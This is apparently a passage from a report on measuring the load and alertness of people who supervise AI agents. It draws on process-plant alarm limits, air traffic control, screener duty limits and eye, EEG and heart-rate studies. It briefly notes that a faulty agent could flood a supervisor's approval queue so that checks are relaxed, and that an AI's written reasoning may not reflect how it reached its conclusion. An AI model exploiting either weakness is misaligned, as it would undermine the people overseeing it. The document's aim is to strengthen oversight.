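The number of waiting requests reflects demand better, but it also depends on the supervisor. Someone who approves requests without reading them has an empty queue, so careless checking looks like spare capacity, as it does with fan-out. The arrival rate of requests is a fairer measure because approving them faster doesn't directly reduce it.

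Requests also differ in how much work they take. Twelve requests an hour need four minutes of attention if each takes 20 seconds, and 48 minutes if each takes four minutes. An estimate of load should therefore multiply the number of each kind of request by the time a proper check takes.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person's attention and must decide whether to search for missing information, carry on with other work or ask the person. It concludes that how often an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses the person's attention, because the value of a question depends on what else is waiting. The paper recommends coordinating the agents' questions centrally and weighing each question against the attention it takes. In its case study, this approach helped when the person was rarely available and searching took a lot of resources, but made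 little difference when the person answered at once.

In the model, the person answers at most one question per period and is available at random. As the paper acknowledges, people often check in for a while and answer several questions in a row. A queue of eight at the start of such a session may be normal, while the same queue after an hour of steady work suggests that the supervisor can't keep up.

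### Alarm limits in control rooms

Process plants have long experience of counting alerts. EEMUA, a British association of companies that run industrial plants, publishes widely used guidance on how many alarms one operator should receive. Its benchmarks for the long-term average in steady operation are:

| Average alarm rate | EEMUA's judgement |
| --- | --- |
| More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
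| One every two minutes | Likely to be over-demanding |
| One every five minutes | Manageable |
| Less than one every ten minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |

An average can hide the busiest periods, which matter most. A plant with 140 alarms in 24 hours meets the strictest of these benchmarks even if 100 of those alarms arrive within the same ten minutes. EEMUA therefore has separate benchmarks for the period after a major upset, when it considers fewer than 10 alarms in ten minutes manageable and more than 100 definitely excessive. The American standard ISA-18.2 defines an alarm flood as more than 10 alarms in ten minutes.

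Alert rates in some other workplaces are much higher. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a survey by the security company Vectra AI in which teams that watch for computer intrusions received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. Even if ten people on duty around the clock shared the alerts equally, each would get one about every three minutes. The paper also cites up to 350 alarms per bed per day in intensive care, or about one every four minutes from a single patient.

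The plant benchmarks don't apply directly to supervising AI agents. A supervisor who handles 200 approval requests in an eight-hour day gets one every 2.4 minutes on average, close to the rate that EEMUA considers over-demanding. But a plant alarm should require the operator to act, while many approval requests take only seconds to handle. The benchmarks are also guidance for designing alarm systems, not measured points at which operators begin to miss faults.

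A company can also meet an alarm limit by raising the threshold for every alarm, but this could suppress warnings of real faults. Removing alarms that require no action is safer, and it also reduces the false alarms that lead people to ignore other alarms.

### Traffic that is hard to control

Air traffic control has tried to improve on simple counts. Each controller is responsible for a block of airspace called a sector, and the number of aircraft in it is the usual starting point for estimating workload. But 12 aircraft cruising in the same direction are much easier to handle than 12 that are climbing, descending and crossing paths.

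In 1998, a NASA team led by Irene Laudeman proposed a measure called dynamic density to capture this difference. It starts with the number of aircraft and adds the number that are changing heading, speed or altitude, the number that are close together, and the number of predicted conflicts. Each factor is weighted by how much work it creates. Researchers test such formulas by asking controllers to rate their workload every few minutes and checking how closely the results match the ratings.

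The number of aircraft predicts these ratings fairly well by itself, and complexity measures improve the prediction. The improvement varies by sector, so a formula that works in one may need new weights in another. Loft, Sanderson and colleagues reviewed the research in 2007 and found a strong relationship between traffic demands and controllers' workload, but one that depended on how controllers set priorities and managed their effort. For example, a controller who sees traffic building up may stop offering pilots shortcuts and keep everyone on standard routes, so that each aircraft takes less attention.

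They concluded that controllers' workload can't be modelled well without also modelling these strategies. The same is true of supervising agents, since a supervisor who expects a busy hour can delay launching another agent. Workload ratings are also only loosely related to performance, so a formula that predicts the ratings well may still predict missed faults poorly.

### Estimating a submariner's load from the submarine

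Conklin and colleagues propose extending this approach by using the submarine's own instruments instead of sensors on the crew. In the proposed arrangement, the fire control technician on watch, a sailor who tracks other vessels and plans the use of weapons, would also monitor the security of a network of nearly a thousand devices. An AI system would flag suspicious events and write out its reasoning for the technician to review.

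Some of its alerts would concern real intrusions and others an outdated printer. Some would never clear, because they come from the way the system was installed. The authors expect the technician to learn to ignore the display. They rule out brain and heart sensors as too invasive or fragile for a submarine, but the combat system already records how busy the boat is. Their rules turn those records into a level of load:

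| What the boat records | High load | Medium load | Low load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergencies and weapons | Weapon powered, man overboard, torpedo in the water, or countermeasures display active | | |
| Depth | At periscope depth or travelling on the surface | Surfaced for communications, or at the dock | Deep |
| Contacts (other vessels being tracked) | More than 15 | 5 to 15 | Fewer than 5, or all more than about 3 nautical miles away |
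| Hull openings | Torpedo tube or divers' chamber open | | |
| Manoeuvres | Three or more in the past hour | | |
| Training | | | Training displays or simulated data active |

The rules' thresholds overlap, and the authors acknowledge that they need calibration. For example, a boat with 20 contacts, all of them distant, meets the conditions for both high and low load. Any emergency makes the load high, but the rules don't otherwise specify which level to assign when rows give different ones.

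The proposal also estimates the boat's exposure to cyberattack, separately from load. Exposure rises when the boat is communicating or has an active outside connection, because an intruder has a way in. A routine communications session may create little work but considerable exposure, so the system should show the technician more alerts. While the boat is evading a torpedo with no outside connection, load is high and exposure is low, so minor alerts can wait.

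Conklin and colleagues leave several available signals out of their estimate of the technician's load. They exclude routine displays, navigation and the phase of the mission because these don't distinguish busy periods from quiet ones well enough. They also exclude the rate at which displays change and the number of alerts unrelated to cybersecurity, because an attack could affect both. If a flood of alarms made the technician appear overloaded, the system would start hiding minor alerts, and an attacker could cause such a flood on purpose. Any company that relaxes its checks on AI agents when the supervisor's queue gets long would have the same weakness, since a faulty agent can fill the queue.

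To decide what to show, the system would combine the technician's estimated capacity, which falls as load rises, with the risk of each alert. It would judge risk partly from the AI's confidence and from signs that the written reasoning might not reflect how the AI reached its conclusion. Long reasoning also takes longer to review, so its length would count against the technician's available capacity. Each alert would then get one of four treatments:

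- the AI handles it and keeps a record;
- the technician checks only the riskiest step in the reasoning;
- the technician checks all of the reasoning;
- the boat sends it to specialists on shore, if it can communicate.

As the technician's capacity falls, the system would hide more alerts. The authors recognise that the technician could then learn to approve the remaining alerts without thinking, so they would keep every hidden alert for later inspection and regularly send the technician some alerts regardless of load.

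Parts of the proposal are inconsistent. Under the rules, active communications raise exposure and leave load unchanged, but a later description of the system lists the number of active communications links as an input to the technician's capacity. That description also lists alert volume, and the authors don't explain how this is consistent with excluding alerts unrelated to cybersecurity. They also claim that the conditions that raise load cut the boat off from help on shore. This holds for a boat that is near the surface but keeping radio silence. Under their depth rule, however, load is low when the boat is deep, which is when it is least able to communicate.

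The rules also assume that the technician has the most capacity when the boat is quiet. Someone who has watched a nearly silent display for three hours may have very little, and the estimate would not show this. The estimate also describes the whole room, so it would be the same whether the technician was rested or exhausted.

Conklin and colleagues have not tested any of this on a crew. They call their central claim, that conditions aboard predict when people review alerts less well, "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result". One test would be to plant alerts of equal difficulty and see whether technicians miss more of them when the estimated load is high. If the load estimate added nothing to the AI's own confidence, they say, their proposal would amount to the existing practice of choosing alerts by risk alone.

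## Time on station

Time on station is how long a supervisor has been continuously on duty at the task. On a submarine, a duty roster can show how long the technician has been sitting at the display, which records of depth and nearby vessels can't. Time on station takes almost no effort to record and is hard to falsify. A manager also knows it in advance, since someone who starts at 14:00 and takes no break will reach two hours at 16:00.

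Time on station measures how long a supervisor has been working, not what condition they are in. Two supervisors who have each been on duty for 90 minutes get the same reading even if one slept well and the other has been awake since the previous morning.

### The same half-hour, rested and exhausted

Marando, Matthews and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of time on task, sleep deprivation, and time of day*, kept 21 people awake for 62 hours. Every eight hours, the participants drove for 30 minutes along a monotonous simulated country road. The number of crashes varied between drives, even though time on station was the same for each.

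| Test | Hours awake | Average crashes per drive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day 1, 09:00 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Day 1, 17:00 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Day 2, 01:00 | 18 | 1.6 |
| Day 2, 09:00 | 26 | 21.8 |
| Day 2, 17:00 | 34 | 7.5 |
| Day 3, 01:00 | 42 | 19.2 |
| Day 3, 09:00 | 50 | 46.7 |
| Day 3, 17:00 | 58 | 18.2 |

Drivers crashed about a third as often after 34 hours without sleep as after 26, so hours awake don't fully explain the crash rate. The difference is presumably due to the body's daily rhythm, which favours alertness in the late afternoon. Time on task had a smaller, separate effect. Drivers strayed further from the centre of the lane in the second 15 minutes of a drive than in the first.

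Few supervisors stay awake for 26 hours, but ordinary night work also affects attention. In *Acute Sleep Deprivation and Circadian Misalignment*, lapses on the psychomotor vigilance task were three times as frequent on the first night shift as in the daytime. *Effects of Shift Work on the Postural and Psychomotor Performance* (Narciso, Barela and colleagues, 2016) gave the same test to 20 sleep-laboratory technicians before and after a 12-hour night shift. Their mean reaction time rose by 13% and lapses by 425%. *Effects of Night Work, Sleep Loss and Time on Task* (Basner, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2008) used a task closer to supervision, spotting threats in simulated luggage images. Night work and sleep loss made people less accurate, though this had yet to be confirmed in professional screeners.

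Supervisors may also tire faster at night. *A Preliminary Review of Fatigue Among Rail Staff* describes a study in which fatigue built up faster during night shifts than during day or evening shifts. If that holds for supervisors, a company that limits their time on station should set a shorter limit at night.

### Duty limits and where they came from

Airports and air traffic control have long limited time on station. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2016) says that people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch, and then review none for at least 10. The limit applies only when images arrive without interruption, and a screener may spend the 10 minutes on another job. (The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) has since amended parts of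 the regulation, so an airport should check the current wording.)

The limits for British air traffic controllers come from the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *CAA Decision to amend AMC and GM for UK Reg (EU) 2017/373* (2021), in force since March 2022. Following them is one accepted way for an employer to meet its legal duty to manage fatigue.

| Who | Longest stretch without a break | Break |
| --- | --- | --- |
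| EU X-ray screeners (2016 text) | 20 minutes | At least 10 minutes without images |
| US X-ray screeners (practice in 2015) | 30 minutes | About an hour |
| UK controllers, normally | 2 hours | At least 30 minutes |
| UK controllers, when work is light and comes in bursts | 4 hours | 60 minutes after 4 hours |
| UK controllers on shifts that start between 05:30 and 05:59 | 1.5 hours | 15 minutes for each hour worked |

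The American figures come from *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015), a paper on US Transportation Security Administration screeners. The paper says it was "unclear where this limit originated", although people often cited vigilance research when asked.

The European limit has a similarly vague origin. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) says the limit is not backed by clear evidence about how long screeners can keep up their performance. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a belief that the limit came from vigilance research, citing a conversation with an airport security expert.

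Speed and colleagues doubt that vigilance research is the right guide for X-ray screening. In the 42 vigilance studies that See pooled, no signal lasted longer than 1.5 seconds, so an observer who looked away could miss it entirely. An X-ray image stays on the screen until the screener moves the belt, and the screener can bring a bag back. Similarly, an approval prompt stays on the screen until someone responds, while entries in a scrolling log move out of view. A company might therefore need different limits on time on station for the two tasks, even when the same person handles both.

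EU law sets no limits in hours for air traffic controllers, so each employer has to set its own. EASA (2024), the EU's aviation safety agency, explains that there was no consensus on the numbers when the rules were drawn up in 2015 and 2017.

The British rule that doubles the permitted stretch when work is light rests on the assumption that fatigue comes from the work. If monotony is the cause, four quiet hours could be more tiring than two busy ones. *Assessing Fatigue Risk and Mitigation Strategies for Air Traffic Controllers*, by Vrancken, Cabon and colleagues, reports both work demands and monotony among the top five contributors to critical levels of fatigue: night shifts, difficult weather, monotonous traffic, accumulated sleep debt and long hours without breaks.

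### Do breaks restore detection?

A half-hour break fully restored the performance of Mackworth's clock-watchers, but performance has declined little in experiments with X-ray images. In the 2020 study by Buser and colleagues, screeners examined simulated baggage for an hour, either continuously or with a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes. Neither group became worse at distinguishing threats. The breaks did reduce distress, which might justify keeping them.

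In another experiment, summarised in the 2023 paper, Chavaillaz and colleagues gave novices 10-minute breaks every 20 minutes, 5-minute breaks every 20 minutes, or breaks whenever they liked. They found no difference in performance.

In a four-month trial at an international airport, described in the 2023 paper, one group of 22 screeners could review images for up to an hour, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. The two groups caught almost the same share of planted weapon images (85.5% and 85.7%).

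Within the group that worked longer, the effect of time depended on the pace. Buser and colleagues fitted a model of this form, where time is minutes into the session and pace is the average number of images reviewed per minute since it began:

log-odds of a hit = a + b × time + c × pace + d × (time × pace) + adjustments for date, time of day, screener and session

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a hit to the chance of a miss. The product term lets the effect of time change with the pace. Without it, 40 minutes of screening would have the same effect on the log-odds whether the pace was frantic or leisurely. The paper's estimates imply the following hit rates for a typical screener around midday. "Early" and "late" mean one standard deviation below and above the average time, and "slow" and "fast" mean the same for pace.

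| Pace | Early in the session | Late in the session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 87% | 88% |
| Average | 87% | 85% |
| Fast | 87% | 81% |

The decline was clear only at a fast pace. An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, also described in the paper, found the same pattern. When screeners reviewed more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, so the share of threats they missed more than doubled, from 6% to 13%.

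These results favour a limit that depends on pace, but the trial's design weakens the case for longer sessions. Screeners could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged only 35 minutes, so the people still working after 50 minutes may have been those who felt best. The paper also measured pace by the number of images each screener reviewed, which depends on the screener's speed as well as the number of passengers arriving. Someone who stops looking carefully will review more images per minute and miss more threats, and those misses will appear in the model as an effect of heavy load.

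None of these airport studies shows whether a change of task works as well as rest. In the trial, people in both groups either took a break or moved to another position at the checkpoint after a session, and the paper doesn't compare breaks with changes of position.

Whether a change of task helps may depend on the kind of fatigue. Chong and Baldwin distinguish passive fatigue, which comes from dull work, from active fatigue, which comes from prolonged mental load, and from fatigue caused by lack of sleep. A change of task should help most with passive fatigue. A supervisor who moves from an hour of difficult approvals to difficult code review gets little rest, and one who has been up all night needs sleep. Supervisors with these different kinds of fatigue could all have the same time on station.

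### Minutes, requests and runs of harmless requests

Minutes are only one way to measure exposure for someone who supervises AI agents. A company could also count the requests the supervisor has answered, or the harmless requests that have arrived in a row.

Suppose Ben and Chloe both start at 09:00 and work for two hours without a break. Ben gets a request every six minutes, and none is faulty. Chloe gets one every 36 seconds. Her 190th request is faulty, and she catches it.

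| At 11:00 | Ben | Chloe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes on station | 120 | 120 |
| Requests answered | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless requests since the last fault caught | 20 | 10 |
| Time spent reading, at 20 seconds a request | 7 minutes | 67 minutes |

Chloe and Ben are due for a break at the same time if breaks depend on minutes worked. Chloe needed one long ago if they depend on the number of requests handled. Anthropic's testers refused few dangerous commands after 50 requests, a point Chloe passed at half past nine and Ben would not reach until two in the afternoon. Ben is the greater worry if the measure is how many harmless requests each has seen in a row.

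Each way of measuring time on station suits a different explanation of why people miss faults. Counting requests makes sense if each judgement uses up some of a person's capacity. Counting minutes may be better if boredom is the problem, because it includes time spent waiting, which took up 113 of Ben's 120 minutes. The number of harmless requests in a row matters if people stop expecting faults.

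People who watched simulated surveillance cameras did worse when targets were rare, as in Baddeley and Colquhoun's experiment with disks. They missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours, and 25% when threats were more frequent, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*. Time on station was the same in both conditions, so it can't account for the difference.

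The run of harmless requests is the hardest of the three to count. If Ben approves a faulty request without noticing the fault, the request seems harmless to him and adds to the run, even if an auditor later finds the fault. The count should therefore restart only when he catches a fault or someone tells him about one he missed.

Until there is better evidence, a company could offer a break after a set number of minutes or a set number of requests, whichever comes first. Ben would sit at his screen for five hours without a break if the limit were based only on requests, and a limit based only on minutes would give Chloe a break no sooner than Ben, even though her morning was harder.

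### Finding out which clock predicts misses

Ordinary logs are a poor way to compare minutes and requests as measures of time on station, because the two rise together during a shift. Anthropic's test has the same problem, since a tester who had answered 50 prompts had probably also been working longer than one who had answered five.

A company could separate the effect of time on station from the effect of the number of requests handled by assigning the pace of requests at random and planting one faulty request in each session. A supervisor reaches the 50th request after two hours at 25 requests an hour, but after 30 minutes at 100 an hour.

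| Pace | Requests after 30 minutes | Requests after 120 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 an hour | 12 or 13 | 50 |
| 100 an hour | 50 | 200 |

The company would also plant faults at the start of some sessions, because a faster pace can cause more misses from the outset. It could then compare how far detection falls from that starting level at each pace. If the decline depends on time worked, detection should have fallen equally at both paces by the two-hour mark. If it depends on the number of requests, detection should fall by the same amount after 50 requests, whether they took 30 minutes or two hours.

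This design has six combinations of pace and moment. Distinguishing a hit rate of 80% from one of 60% takes 80 planted cases per combination, so the company would need 480 sessions, or about ten from each of 50 supervisors. Comparing two declines takes more data than comparing two hit rates, so even with 480 sessions the company could detect only large differences between the clocks.

To test whether the length of a run of harmless requests affects supervisors' performance, the company could plant an obvious fault in half of the sessions, ten requests before the fault it scores. If supervisors who catch the obvious fault do better on the scored one, the length of the run probably matters. But they might also do better because they realised someone was testing them, and a company that plants faults every day would want to know how quickly that effect wears off.

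### Where the clock is reliable

Time on station's main strength as a proxy is early warning. A manager can have a replacement ready before a supervisor reaches the limit, whereas a slow response or a missed planted case shows up only after attention may already have fallen. Supervisors who know about the clock can't slow it down, but they may be able to reset it by logging out briefly. Buser and colleagues guarded against broken-up records by treating two sessions less than two minutes apart as one.

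The link between time on station and a supervisor's mental state is much weaker, as Marando's half-hour drives show. Longer exposure does lead to more misses in some tasks, such as fast-paced screening, but people differ too much for one time limit to suit everyone. In the airport trial, differences between screeners accounted for 5.5 times as much of the variation in hits as time on station, pace, date and time of day combined.

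Screeners also disagreed about when the work became difficult. The average answer was 39 minutes, with a standard deviation of nine, so a limit of 40 minutes would come too late for about half of them. A company can allow for some of this variation by letting supervisors stop before the limit without having to justify it. In the trial, screeners ended 129 of 1,170 sessions early for reasons of their own.

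## Eye, brain and heart measurements

Signals from the body might show whether a supervisor is rested or exhausted, which a duty clock can't. A camera can track the supervisor's eyelids and gaze during work, electrodes on the scalp can record brain activity, and a wristband can time heartbeats. All of these signals also change for reasons unrelated to attention.

| Signal | What it tracks best | What else changes it |
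| --- | --- | --- |
| Eyelid closure | Falling asleep | Squinting, looking down, the device's definition of "closed" |
| Blinks | Tiredness over a long session | Dry air, contact lenses, close reading |
| Gaze spread | How widely someone searches the display | Screen layout, where the work happens to be |
| Pupil size | Brief mental effort | Light, emotion, drugs |
| Brain rhythms (EEG) | The slide from alert to drowsy, large changes in load | Muscle tension, eye movements, the kind of task |
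| Heart rate variability | General arousal or strain | Breathing, posture, exercise, caffeine |
| Brain blood flow | Sustained mental work | Breathing, blood pressure, the position of the probe |

### Eyelids, pupils and gaze

The best-tested eye measure is PERCLOS, the percentage of time that the eyes are at least 80% closed. A camera measures the gap between the eyelids many times a second, and software calculates

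PERCLOS = 100 × time with the eyes at least 80% closed ÷ length of the window

PERCLOS is the percentage of time that a person's eyes are at least 80% closed. It rises when people are drowsy because they close their eyes slowly and reopen them late. Suppose a supervisor blinks 15 times in one minute, and each blink keeps the eyes at least 80% closed for a tenth of a second. The supervisor's eyes also droop shut three times, for a second each. They are at least 80% closed for 4.5 of the 60 seconds, so PERCLOS is 7.5%.

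Some devices would give a figure other than 7.5%. Abe (2023) found in *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness* that some studies leave out blinks shorter than a cut-off of between a quarter and half a second, which would lower the figure to 5%. Others count the eye as closed whenever the camera can't find the pupil. These differences may affect the result. In one experiment that Abe reviews, 22 young adults took a reaction test and drove a simulator after a sleepless night. One device measured more eye closure than after normal sleep, and another measured no change.

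PERCLOS detects severe sleepiness well. In a 1998 test, ten people stayed awake for 42 hours, and PERCLOS tracked their lapses on the psychomotor vigilance task more closely than EEG or blink measures did. PERCLOS also rises when people miss sounds, so the misses can't all be due to closed eyes blocking their view. Milder sleepiness is harder to detect. In a study of 41 drivers cited by Abe, PERCLOS didn't differ between those who had lost no sleep, two hours of sleep and four hours.

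The readings can also come too late to help. *Driver drowsiness estimation using EEG signals with a dynamical encoder–decoder modeling framework* calculates PERCLOS over one-minute windows that start every 30 seconds. One driver's value barely passed 30% in rested drives but reached 90% to 100% in fatigued ones. At 90%, a supervisor's eyes would be shut for 54 seconds of the minute, so they would already have stopped monitoring the system.

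The tasks closest to supervision gave the least encouraging result. Ten people who stayed awake for up to 28 hours showed no change in PERCLOS while they searched for targets or did a simulated drone task. Their PERCLOS didn't change during the reaction test either, so the device may have been at fault. Abe also warns that PERCLOS may miss inattention unrelated to sleepiness. It might detect Ana's exhaustion but could miss Ben's indifference, because he is rested and his eyes would be wide open.

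Mental effort widens the pupils within a second or so. Researchers usually subtract the pupil's diameter just before an event from its diameter afterwards, so a change from 3.6 to 3.9 millimetres counts as a response of 0.3 millimetres. Mental effort rarely widens the pupil by more than half a millimetre, while changes in light can alter its diameter by several millimetres. When a supervisor switches from a dark terminal window to a white web page, their pupils shrink, and this may be mistaken for a drop in mental effort.

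The eyes move in jumps, called saccades, between short pauses, called fixations. An eye tracker can count both and calculate gaze spread, for instance as the standard deviation of gaze positions across the screen. A narrow spread can mean that someone has stopped scanning, but it is also normal while reading a long approval request.

### Twelve people and an autopilot

Long sessions and long quiet spells can both dull a supervisor's attention, and most eye studies can't separate the two effects. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to do so. Twelve volunteers aged 24 to 31 supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes, with a short break halfway. They watched four readings (altitude, speed, heading and flap position) that wavered slightly and constantly. Occasionally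 the autopilot changed one of them by a larger amount for three seconds, and participants pressed one of two keys to indicate whether it was right or wrong. It was right if the change went in the same direction as the previous large change, whichever reading that had been, and wrong otherwise.

The wait between changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds. Short waits were the most common, in proportions that stopped people from inferring after a long wait that a change was due. Ficarella's team treated longer waits as a cause of disengagement and time on task as a cause of falling vigilance. They analysed eye data from the four seconds before each change, when nothing important was happening on the screen.

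The table converts their estimates into differences between the shortest and longest waits and between the first and last of ten blocks of events.

| Measure | After 92 seconds instead of 8 | Last block instead of first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response time | About 0.24 seconds slower | No clear change |
| Saccades | 10% fewer | No clear change |
| Fixations | 9% fewer | No clear change |
| Total fixation time | 3% more | 6% less |
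| Blinks | 17% fewer | 64% more |
| Total blink time | No clear change | 22% more |
| Eyelid opening | No clear change | 2% narrower |

After long waits, people blinked less, moved their eyes less and held their gaze longer in one place. Over the session, however, they blinked more. Both effects would apply to a supervisor in a long quiet spell late in a shift, and they would partly cancel out in a simple blink count. These opposite effects may help explain why earlier studies disagree. Ficarella and colleagues cite one in which people blinked less as their vigilance fell and another in which they blinked more.

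The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the study had only twelve people. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the statistical model, runs from about 0.07 to 0.41 seconds for the slowing and from 40% to 92% for the extra blinks. The team also assumed that waiting and time on task affected everyone equally. When they relaxed that assumption, most results held, but the narrowing of the eyelids became uncertain.

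The experiment provides little evidence about missed faults. Waiting made people slower but not clearly less accurate, and they judged about 90% of the changes correctly. However, the analysis left out changes that participants didn't answer, so it can't show whether people missed more changes after a long wait. These unanswered changes are the closest thing in the experiment to missed faults. The paper reports that they made up about 10% of trials, but the 1,533 responses it analysed are 16% fewer than the 1,824 that twelve people could have given.

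The evidence for falling vigilance is also weaker than the evidence for disengagement, because responses did not slow over the session and, if anything, got slightly faster. Ficarella's team use this to argue that boredom and fatigue probably didn't cause the eye changes, but it is also evidence against falling vigilance. The extra blinking may be an early sign of tiredness that had not yet affected performance, or just a normal effect of looking at a screen for an hour.

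The team also trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict from eye measurements whether each person's next response would be fast or slow. Its best accuracy was 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. If it were equally accurate on both kinds of response, it would correctly identify 28 of 50 slow responses and wrongly flag 22 of 50 fast ones as slow. The test was also easier than real use, because the team had removed responses close to each person's median and tested the classifier on the same people it was trained on. The eye measurements contain some information about the next response, but far too little to act on for one supervisor at one moment.

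### Brain rhythms

EEG electrodes pick up the small voltages that large groups of neurons produce when they are active in sync. Software cuts the recording into pieces a second or two long, discards those spoiled by movement, and calculates how much power the rest contain at each frequency. Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues (2019), in *Brain Connectivity Analysis Under Semantic Vigilance and Enhanced Mental States*, put theta waves at about 4 to 8 cycles a second, alpha at 8 to 13 and beta at 13 to 30. They report that alpha tends to grow stronger the longer people work at a task. The frequencies vary from person to person, so some researchers first find each person's alpha peak with the eyes closed and set the bands around it.

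A well-known way to combine the bands is the engagement index:

engagement = beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

The index is based on the idea that beta power rises when people are alert, while alpha and theta power rise when they are not. Suppose a supervisor starts with a beta power of 6, an alpha power of 10 and a theta power of 8, which gives an index of 6 ÷ (10 + 8) = 0.33. An hour later, alpha has risen to 15 and theta to 9, so the index has fallen to 0.25. But tense muscles in the jaw or forehead produce signals at the same frequencies as beta. If they raised the measured beta power to 9, the index would be 0.38, and the supervisor would seem more engaged than at the start.

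Theta is also a problem, because it often rises when people work harder. *Machine learning performance in EEG-based mental workload classification across task types* (Pušica, Mijović and colleagues, 2025) notes that this rise can signal either a heavier load or drowsiness, depending on the setting, and that not everyone shows it. The engagement index would fall in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish an overloaded supervisor from a sleepy one.

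Some comparisons have found that EEG carries more information about workload than other body signals. But Pušica's team reviewed 83 studies and found that the best classifiers were markedly less accurate when people did several tasks at once and each task came up at varying rates, as happens when someone supervises four agents. Most of the studies also distinguished only two levels of load, and basic EEG frequency measures don't separate intermediate levels well.

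### Testing EEG on air traffic controllers

Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, looked for an EEG pattern of falling vigilance in students and then tested it on professionals. Thirteen students wore 61 electrodes while doing the psychomotor vigilance task twice, for ten minutes each time. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish each student's first minute from the ninth, when reactions were slowest. The resulting vigilance score correlated with reaction time at only −0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation within a person. Alpha power rose as reactions slowed, as expected, but so did beta power at the front of the head, which the engagement index would count as greater engagement.

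The professionals were Italian air traffic controllers (ten according to the abstract, fourteen according to the methods section) who watched highly automated simulated traffic. The classifier's accuracy reached 84% in this group and fell by 4% to 17% when the team cut the electrodes to two. A headset with two electrodes seems much more practical for a workplace than a cap with 61.

The team labelled the controllers' vigilance by time, assuming it was high at the start of a quiet session and low at the end. The 84% is therefore the classifier's accuracy at telling early recordings from late ones, and does not show that it could detect lapses in attention. The figure is also the highest accuracy that any cut-off could have achieved on the test data, whereas a working system has to fix its cut-off beforehand.

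### Automation that responds to the score

The recordings came from *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019), an earlier experiment that used an EEG score to decide how much work to give the controller. Fourteen controllers each supervised two 45-minute scenarios with about 100 aircraft. In one, automation stayed at its highest level. In the other, the system checked the controller's score every five minutes. If the score had been mostly low, the system returned some tasks to the controller, enlarged the controller's area and asked questions about the traffic. When the score recovered, the system took the tasks back.

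Each controller first did a 15-minute calibration session, with two questions about the traffic in the first five minutes and nothing to do afterwards. The software learned to score the first five minutes as 1 and the last five as 0. The score was a weighted sum of the power in several frequency bands at different places on the head, averaged over 30 seconds:

score = w₁ × power₁ + w₂ × power₂ + … + constant

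The mean score was 0.51 with adaptation and 0.42 without it. With adaptation, controllers spent 39% of the time in what the system classed as low vigilance, instead of 60%, and the score declined by 21% over the scenario, instead of 50%.

This does not show that controllers would have detected more problems. Di Flumeri and colleagues say they could not measure performance because full automation left the controllers with no task that could be scored. The system was designed to raise the measure that improved, and that measure could rise whether or not the controllers became better at detecting problems.

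The score may have risen simply because the controllers were busier. It measured how closely their brain activity resembled that in the first minutes of calibration, when they were expecting and answering questions, and the adaptation gave them more questions and more to do. Using the mouse more could also have contributed. For this reason, Sebastiani's team excluded electrodes over the brain area that controls the hands, but the original system used alpha power from a neighbouring region.

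The eye-tracking evidence is also inconclusive. Controllers looked at new aircraft sooner in the adaptive scenario, but at the lower level of automation they also had to accept new aircraft by hand, which could explain the difference. They made slightly fewer fixations per second with adaptation (4.3, against 4.6 without it). Di Flumeri's team interpreted this as more careful looking, but in Ficarella's experiment fewer fixations were a sign of disengagement, so a manager shouldn't read much into a drop in fixations.

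Di Flumeri's team suggest comparing their system with one that hands tasks back at random times. That comparison matters because the EEG may be unnecessary. In the early complacency experiments, people caught more failures when the automation's reliability changed every ten minutes, regardless of their brain activity. A better test would compare three versions (EEG-driven, random and no adaptation) and include a few conflicts that the automation fails to handle, to measure how many the controllers catch.

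### Blood flow and heartbeat

Blood flow in the brain changes over seconds, more slowly than EEG. The ultrasound method used in vigilance research converts the change in the echo's frequency into a speed:

speed = speed of sound × change in frequency ÷ (2 × original frequency × cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between the beam and the artery. Sound travels through tissue at about 1,540 metres a second, so if a two-megahertz beam points straight along the artery, a change of 1,560 cycles a second means the blood is moving at 60 centimetres a second. If the probe then slips by 25 degrees and nobody corrects for it, the reading drops by 9% even if the blood's speed hasn't changed. Holding one's breath raises blood flow because carbon dioxide widens the brain's blood vessels. Near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the forehead to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries, is easier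 to wear, but blood in the scalp and movement of the sensor also affect its readings.

A wristband is far more practical. Heart rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats. A nerve that slows the heart makes it speed up and slow down slightly with each breath, and its influence weakens under strain, so the beat becomes more regular. The usual short-term measure, RMSSD, takes the difference between each interval and the next, squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root. Intervals of 800, 840, 810 and 850 milliseconds differ by 40, −30 and 40, so

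RMSSD = √((1,600 + 900 + 1,600) ÷ 3) = 37 milliseconds

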